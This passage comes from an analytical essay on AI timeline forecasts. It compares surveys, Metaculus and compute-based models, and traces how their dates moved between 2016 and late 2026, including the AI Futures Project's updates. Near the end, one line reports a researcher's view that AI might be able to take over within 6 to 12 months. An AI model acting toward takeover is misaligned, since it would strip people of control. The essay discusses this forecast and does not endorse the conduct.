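That is still far better than five forecasts correlated at 0.6. But inviting more researchers would not help AI Impacts remove the shared part of the error.

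The funded authors often disagree, which is the best answer to the charge that they form an echo chamber. Cotra and Davidson built sharply conflicting models for the same employer, and Erdil and Barnett, who both worked at Epoch AI, had median dates for faster economic growth at least 20 years apart. Sarma and colleagues observed the same pattern more generally.

Open Philanthropy's views also do not seem to have shaped those of the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, who expected far less spending on training runs. In her 2020 model for Open Philanthropy, Cotra assumed that a developer would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. The superforecasters expected the most expensive run to cost about $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030. Higher forecasts would have been more accurate, since the leading runs of the mid-2020s cost hundreds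 of millions of dollars.

The reviews disagree about dates but share a framework. Cotra, Davidson and Karnofsky all accepted that AI might cause a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and that a probability for each year is a sensible way to describe when. Some of the reviewers of semi-informative priors rejected that framework, objecting to expressing such deep uncertainty as one number. Critics who agree with them will find few alternatives in these reviews. Still, the differences in dates are evidence against an echo chamber in the ordinary sense, which should produce similar answers.

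### Agreement between "independent" methods

Sarma and colleagues rely most explicitly on independence between methods. They write that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and that this consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal." They add in a note that they rated this signal high for its consistency and independence, not its accuracy.

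The methods are independent in how they produce their estimates. A survey counts researchers' answers, a forecasting site pools its users' predictions, and a model multiplies quantities such as the price of chips, so a coding mistake in the model would not affect the survey. But the people involved respond to the same events and often to one another. Metaculus users can read the survey and the models before they make a prediction, modellers use their own judgement for the inputs that matter most, and researchers answering a survey may have seen headlines about the forecasts and the models. With a correlation of 0.6 between each pair, three methods provide about as much information as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 1.4, independent ones.

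The evidence that Sarma and colleagues cite for the trend also overlaps. Their table of signals lists three sources: AI Impacts' survey, Metaculus, and Todd's review. Todd took two of his five groups from the survey and Metaculus, so his review partly repeats them. Sarma and colleagues also cite the "independent" assessment by Negele and colleagues, which took most of its forecasts from Todd and Epoch AI. A reader might count four sources in agreement, but Todd's review and the assessment by Negele and colleagues largely report forecasts from elsewhere in the same chain of citations.

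Sarma and colleagues are more careful elsewhere, warning that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can cause correlated errors. They also decline to treat companies' spending as confirmation of companies' forecasts, because the firms that invest the largest amounts often make the boldest predictions, and the spending and predictions support each other. The same caution applies when the forecasts on a site match a model that the site's users have read.

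We should expect the methods to agree after any striking advance in AI, even if nobody had read anyone else's forecast. When a new system does something that researchers, forecasters and modellers all thought was years away, all three groups should move their dates earlier. The advance is real evidence, but all three revisions rest on it, so together they count as only one piece of evidence. The measured growth of computation and the increasing length of the tasks that AI can complete are a better guide to whether the dates should have moved than the number of methods that gave earlier dates.

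Some of the proposals in the RAND review would produce more independent forecasts. Sarma and colleagues want funders to support cognitive scientists, historians of technology and economists who work with statistical models, and to pay separate teams to reproduce the influential models and challenge their assumptions. They say nobody had done this systematically for biological anchors or for Davidson's later model of how fast AI would improve. A second team that estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from its own data might have found Cotra's largest error before it spread to several reviews.

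## How the headline dates moved, and why

In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By 2025 three reviews treated AGI around 2030 as plausible. Someone who gave AGI a 15% chance by 2030 could have agreed with all four, so the move from 2036 to 2030 need not reflect a large change of mind. The reviews differed in what they forecast and how they stated their results.

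| Review | Year | Target | Form of result | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser | 2015–16 | HLMI, covering 95% of occupations | 70% interval | 2026 to 2136 |
| Karnofsky | 2016 | Transformative AI | Minimum probability | At least 10% by 2036 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI | Probabilities for three dates | More than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, about two-thirds by 2100 |
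| Epoch AI | 2023 | Transformative AI or AGI | Two weighted averages | Medians of 2089 (models) and 2045 (judgements) |
| Our World in Data | 2023 | Transformative AI | Description of the majority view | Even chance by about 2072 |
| AI Impacts' summary page | 2023 | Human-level AI | Medians by type of source | 2050s (surveys), 2030s (forecasting sites) |
| Convergence Analysis | 2024 | Transformative AI or AGI | Range of medians | About 2034 to 2064 |
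| 80,000 Hours | 2025 | AGI | 25% dates for five groups | Realistic possibility before 2030 |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | AI matching the top 1% of adults at non-physical tasks | Statement of plausibility | Plausible by 2030 |
| Negele and colleagues | 2025 | AI matching people at most cognitive work | Window | Plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier |
| International AI Safety Report | 2024–26 | General progress in AI | List of possible speeds | No date |
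| Sarma and colleagues | 2026 | AGI | Direction of change | No date endorsed; several methods centre on the 2030s |

Karnofsky's wording for 2036 changed from "at least 10%" to "more than 10%", but both figures are minimums, so we can infer little about his opinion from the change. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes even the 2016 figure as "greater than 10%". If he had meant exactly 10% both times, he would have become slightly more optimistic about progress, because the same probability now covered 15 years instead of 20, or about 0.7% a year instead of 0.5%.

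### Changes that need no change of opinion

Much of the apparent shift between 2023 and 2025 came from how the reviews presented their results. Epoch AI's judgement-based average had a median of 2045, and two years later 80,000 Hours drew attention to the possibility of AGI before 2030. But four of the five groups in the later review had published medians, which were 2047, 2031, 2060 and 2041, and the mean of these is also 2045. The later review sounded more urgent mainly because 80,000 Hours compared the dates by which each group gave a 25% chance of AGI, and asked whether it could arrive early.

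The milestone being forecast also changed. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, while Google DeepMind and Negele et al. asked only about non-physical or cognitive work. Leaving out physical tasks should make the forecast date earlier.

Metaculus users forecast two versions of AGI, which gives a rough idea of how much a definition can matter. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, describes the easier version as an AI that can pass a college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder version, which 80,000 Hours used, includes a robotics test. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), users in February 2026 expected the easier version in February 2028 and the harder one in July 2033. A reader who confused the two questions could mistake this gap of more than five years for a change in the forecasts.

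Karnofsky's 2060 and Epoch AI's 2045 differ partly because the two reviews used different sources. Both took almost the same date from the AI Impacts survey, and Epoch AI also included Karnofsky's own estimate. Epoch AI's average was earlier because of forecasts from Metaculus and Samotsvety and Cotra's personal forecast, which together had 80% of the weight among the judgement-based forecasts. Karnofsky had not used any of these three. But opinion had also changed. The Metaculus median was 2055 when Karnofsky published his essay and 2039 when Epoch AI collected its data, so adding Metaculus in 2021 would have made much less difference.

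The choice of people matters in the same way. When Toner wrote about how short the "long" timelines had become, one reader replied that this was true only in the tech circles she knew. A room of computational physicists had recently laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them.

### Repeated forecasts

Asking the same question again is the best way to isolate a change of opinion. Three sources in these reviews have done so, though in each series something besides opinion also changed.

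| Source and target | Asked | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, HLMI | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts survey, full automation of labour | 2016 | 2138 | 122 |
| | 2022 | 2164 | 142 |
| | 2023 | 2116 | 93 |
| Metaculus, harder version of AGI | 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| | September 2021 | 2055 | 34 |
| | May 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
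| | December 2024 | 2031 | 6–7 |
| | February 2026 | July 2033 | 7 |
| | December 2026 | April 2030 | 3 |
| Cotra, transformative AI | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| | 2022 | 2040 | 18 |

AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical across the three surveys. Opinion did not clearly change from 2016 to 2022, since the date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. In 2023 both dates moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and full automation by 48. The last two surveys were only fourteen months apart, but OpenAI released ChatGPT between them.

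Most respondents were different in each survey. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, and in 2023 AI Impacts added authors from four more venues. The new venues probably don't explain the 13-year drop. Suppose they supplied half the respondents, and authors from the original two venues had not changed their minds. Interpolating between the 2022 survey's figures for 2030 and 2050 suggests the original group would have given HLMI about a 36% chance by 2047. The newcomers would have needed to give 64% to bring the average to 50%. A gap that large between neighbouring research communities is unlikely.

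Analysts' choices can also affect the comparison. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts make judgement calls when fitting a curve to each person's answers and when combining the curves. A trend is reliable only if they make the same choices every year. But according to 80,000 Hours, most of the dates for narrower tasks also fell significantly between 2022 and 2023, which is consistent with a general change of opinion.

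Metaculus users changed their forecast before researchers did. Their median date moved 15 years earlier between September 2021 and May 2022, before ChatGPT was released, while researchers surveyed by AI Impacts that summer gave almost the same date as those surveyed in 2016. The Metaculus question stayed the same, but the number of forecasters grew from 314 in October 2022 to about 1,900 in December 2026. Newcomers drawn in by excitement about AI could have moved the median even if no existing forecaster changed their mind.

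Cotra's forecast avoids that problem because it comes from one person. She gave several reasons for moving her median from 2050 to 2040. She now thought developers might be able to train transformative AI on short tasks with quick feedback, which in her model takes far less computation than training on long ones. Deep learning had also kept improving as models grew, with no major sign that the approach was failing. But part of the ten-year change came from a lower bar for transformative AI, which she now pictured as AI that could automate enough research to speed up its own development.

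### Does AI always stay the same distance away?

These forecasts don't fit Platt's law, which suggests that forecasters always place advanced AI the same number of years ahead. If the 45-year wait for HLMI in the 2016 survey had stayed constant, the forecast date would have been 2067 in the 2022 survey and 2068 in the 2023 survey. The actual dates were 2060 and 2047. The wait shortened by about one year per year from 2016 to 2022, as it would if forecasters kept the same date in mind, then fell by 14 years between 2022 and 2023. The wait forecast by Metaculus users fell even faster, from 50 years to three.

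The idea that researchers always predict the same wait fits short-range forecasts better. Alexander compared the dates researchers gave in 2016 and 2022 for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. If the predicted wait had stayed constant, every date would have moved six years later. The median shift was three years later, halfway between that and the zero shift expected if forecasts were stable. The mean shift was only about one year later because three dates moved much earlier: proving publishable theorems (29 years), matching the top competitors in a university mathematics contest (24 years) and writing a bestselling novel (14 years).

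Many respondents seem to have picked a round number of years, which would explain the individual dates more simply than a constant wait. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and six were exactly ten. Eight milestones went from ten years to five, which made their dates just one year later, 2027 instead of 2026. A shift from "ten years" to "five" probably reflects a general sense that progress is faster rather than a new estimate for the particular task.

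Similar round numbers still appear. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in about 2054, 30 years after the survey.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The 2016 survey looked very accurate at first. When Alexander graded its milestones in 2023, he found that researchers had predicted six too early and six too late. The only result outside their 90% range was for the video game *Angry Birds*, where AI still could not beat the best players.

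The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much worse. AI reached nine of the milestones earlier than the median forecast and none later, and eight of those nine dates fell outside the 90% range.

| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
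| Explain its choice of moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

Some of the 2022 dates were for things AI had already done. Respondents, who had published in the field, might have assumed they had misunderstood the question, since a survey about the future would not normally include past events. That would not explain their dates for five other milestones, which they placed four to ten years away and ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey.

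Sources disagree about when researchers expected AI to write simple Python code and about when it first did. 80,000 Hours gives the 2022 respondents' date as about 2027 and the 2023 respondents' date as 2025, while Alexander lists 2025 for the 2022 survey. Alexander's judges decided that AI succeeded in 2021, while 80,000 Hours thought it had possibly done so in 2023 and definitely by 2024. On any combination of these dates, AI wrote simple code earlier than the researchers expected.

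Round-number answers help explain why one survey looked so much more accurate than the other. If an essay-writing machine arrived in 2023, a forecaster who said "seven years" in 2016 would be exactly right, while one who gave a similar answer in 2022 would be badly wrong. The first survey may therefore have succeeded more through luck than insight.

Metaculus has a better record on short questions, but less so for AI than for other subjects. Alexander cites data Vasco Grilo collected on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus outscored a forecast from Laplace's rule of succession by 1.25 on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. The AI questions may have been harder.

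More recent forecasts mostly underestimated AI as well. Todd scored several groups' forecasts, and his own, for the 18 months to October 2026. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most of the others. Most forecasters had also expected AI agents to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and agents did so in April.

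The largest miss was in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports the views of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd, who had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

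In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though not by much. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been about right.

The *AI 2027* scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was fairly close. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

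These results are a good reason to move forecasts of AI's abilities earlier. They are weaker evidence about economic transformation, because most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by 2026.

### The swing of 2025

Forecast timelines shortened in early 2025 and lengthened later that year. In January, AI company leaders were predicting AGI within two to five years. In April, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Many readers missed the difference, so the authors added a note in November to explain it.

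FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) describes how several of the forecasters had by then moved their dates back. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2028 to 2029 because of better models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. Eli Lifland gave a median of about 2032, with a 15–20% chance of AGI by 2027. Nikola Jurkovic had thought AI that could automate more than 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2022 was about three years away, and changed his estimate to about four. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought useful agents would take about a decade, and said the bottleneck was "actually making it work".

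FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the scenario's timeline, had expected superhuman coding to take about three times as long as the other contributors did. It thought companies would prioritize commercial products over using AI to speed up their own research. Six months later, it judged that Anthropic was the only leading company focused heavily on speeding up its research with AI, and took this as weak evidence for its slower forecast. But the evidence behind the next round of early dates came from Anthropic.

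Kokotajlo's published medians show how the swing continued, but the milestone changed along the way.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI, loosely defined | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI, loosely defined | 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
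| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date for an automated coder earlier by more than a year. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar, reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human ones without AI. Because this bar is higher, the later date in August doesn't mean that Kokotajlo had become more cautious. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines as slightly shorter in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

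The Metaculus median for AGI also moved later and then back, from April 2030 in early 2025 to July 2033 in February 2026 and to April 2030 again in December 2026. Shifts of one to three years attract attention when the forecast date is close, but they are small compared with the uncertainty in each forecast. Kokotajlo's 80% interval, for example, spans more than 20 years.

### The forecasts of late 2026

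In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is consistent with METR's figures (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even in their most aggressive model, an effect this large by November had less than a 4% chance.

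They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing speedup from each gain in general AI capability | July or December 2027 |
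| Their own model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The methods agree closely, but they rely heavily on evidence about one company. METR's estimate is also uncertain: METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the same calculation gives AI a speedup of only about 1.2 (1.3 to the power 0.8). When Lifland and colleagues also required their model to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, its dates became later, because progress accelerated less steeply in the runs that matched both months than in most of the runs that matched November alone.

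Other forecasters revised their dates that month. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thought AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. He describes the revisions as responses to the METR report, so they are more like several readings of the same evidence than independent confirmations.

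In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, about two decades later than the dates the AI Futures Project gave a few months afterward.

Differences in definition don't explain most of this gap. A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower milestone than the panel's, but AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as demanding. Lifland and colleagues thought that this, too, might well arrive before 2028. The panel's question also required more than half of the panel to agree that AGI exists. That agreement might come a few years after the technology, but probably not twenty.

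The form of the question makes the gap look smaller than it is. Panel members first gave the probability of AGI before 2100, then named a year assuming it happened. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance this century, with a median year of 2050 if it happens, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050, so their median without that assumption would be later.

The panel also answered before the METR report. But the forecasters who changed their minds in November typically moved their dates by one to three years, and a similar revision would still leave the panel's medians in the 2040s. Most panel members had changed their views little in earlier rounds. Between the first and eighth rounds, 74% stayed within one point of their original forecast on a scale of AI's overall impact, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down. Because the institute compared the same people's answers, this is clearer evidence about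 changes of opinion than a survey with new respondents.

Most of the gap therefore reflects a real disagreement, probably about what happens once AI can do AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect automated research to accelerate progress, so that AI soon surpasses experts in other fields too. Someone can accept a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still put AGI in the 2040s if they expect the remaining work to depend on slow experiments, scarce data or skills that are hard to test.
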